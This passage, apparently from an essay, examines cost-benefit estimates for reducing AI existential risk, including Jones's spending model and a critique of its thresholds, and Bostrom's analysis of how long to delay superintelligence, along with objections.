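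If 10,000 people work on the original programme, each lowers the chance of catastrophe by an average of one in a billion, which still amounts to four expected lives saved per person. Dividing any large project among enough people produces a chance so small that it sounds Pascalian. For example, one inspector's check on one aircraft is very unlikely to prevent a crash. It makes more sense to judge the programme as a whole, and then to ask how much one more person adds to it.

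### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Governments usually count only their own citizens. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, found that even counting only citizens can justify large sums. His paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically assign to a life when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Removing a 0.1% risk is worth $10,000. On the same basis, the research programme above would be worth about $50 to each American, or $17 billion in total.

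Jones then built a model to find the best level of spending. It assumes a single risk of human extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate half of that half. Future generations count for nothing. These are the results:

| Extinction risk without spending | Best yearly spending for ten years |
|---|---|
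| 2% | 23.2% of GDP |
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP |
| 0.1% | nothing |

Jones's equation implies that spending on safety is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 0.24%. Below that, the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other unknowns. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is far more than anyone spends now, and the article gives a figure of at least 1% of GDP, or over $310 billion a year.

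The figures in the table look too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person more than a year and a half of income and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, or less than five months of income. The model appears to count only one of the ten years of spending. Counting all ten raises the threshold tenfold, to about 2.4%, so the best level of spending at a 1% risk becomes zero.

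Neither threshold rules out spending money on a 0.1% risk. Both depend on how much Jones assumes each dollar reduces the risk. Nobody knows that figure, so he tried a wide range. Under his main assumption, cutting the total risk by one hundredth would cost about 3% of a year's GDP, or $900 billion. The programme in the example did it for $1 billion. If even a few measures are that cheap, they are worth funding at a 0.1% risk, although spending several per cent of GDP is not.

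Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Like Jones, they don't rely on the value of future generations, so their argument avoids the enormous numbers that troubled Matthews.

### What delay would cost

Slowing AI development is a different kind of precaution because it postpones the benefits as well as the danger. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could find cures. If it eventually prevented nearly all of these deaths, a 24-day delay would mean about four million more people died. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half of humanity has about the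 same expected toll.

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting can make sense if researchers use the time to reduce the risk. These are the best delays in his basic model:

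| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 1% | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none | 8 months |
| 50% | none | 7 months | 2.6 years |
| 90% | none | 8 months | 1.3 years |
| 99% | under 2 months | 6 months | 9.5 months |

The average person in this model has about a one-in-40 chance of dying during each year of delay. A one-year delay would therefore do more harm than good even if it completely removed a 1% risk. Completely removing a 0.1% risk would justify a delay of only about two weeks.

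These results depend on counting only the life expectancy of people already alive. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that he was working out what this way of counting implies, and that he would not endorse it all things considered. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Another reader asked why Bostrom gave so little attention to medical research that might extend lives without superintelligence. If such research succeeded, far fewer people would die while superintelligence was delayed.

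The objection about future generations is strongest for extinction, which would prevent all of them from existing, unlike a disaster that killed four billion people but left a civilisation able to recover. Someone who cares greatly about the distant future could therefore accept a longer delay to avoid a 0.1% risk of extinction than to avoid the same risk of such a disaster.

To be justified, a delay also has to make AI safer, which it may not do. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret projects or less careful countries. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an extra month is valuable only because safety research makes progress during it. Without that progress, the extra month just prolongs people's exposure to existing systems.

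The best time to pause is also disputed. Bostrom often favours developing AI quickly and pausing for a few months or years just before its full release, because researchers could then study the system itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that delaying a pause is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier findings would have become outdated. Otherwise, pausing sooner protects people for longer.
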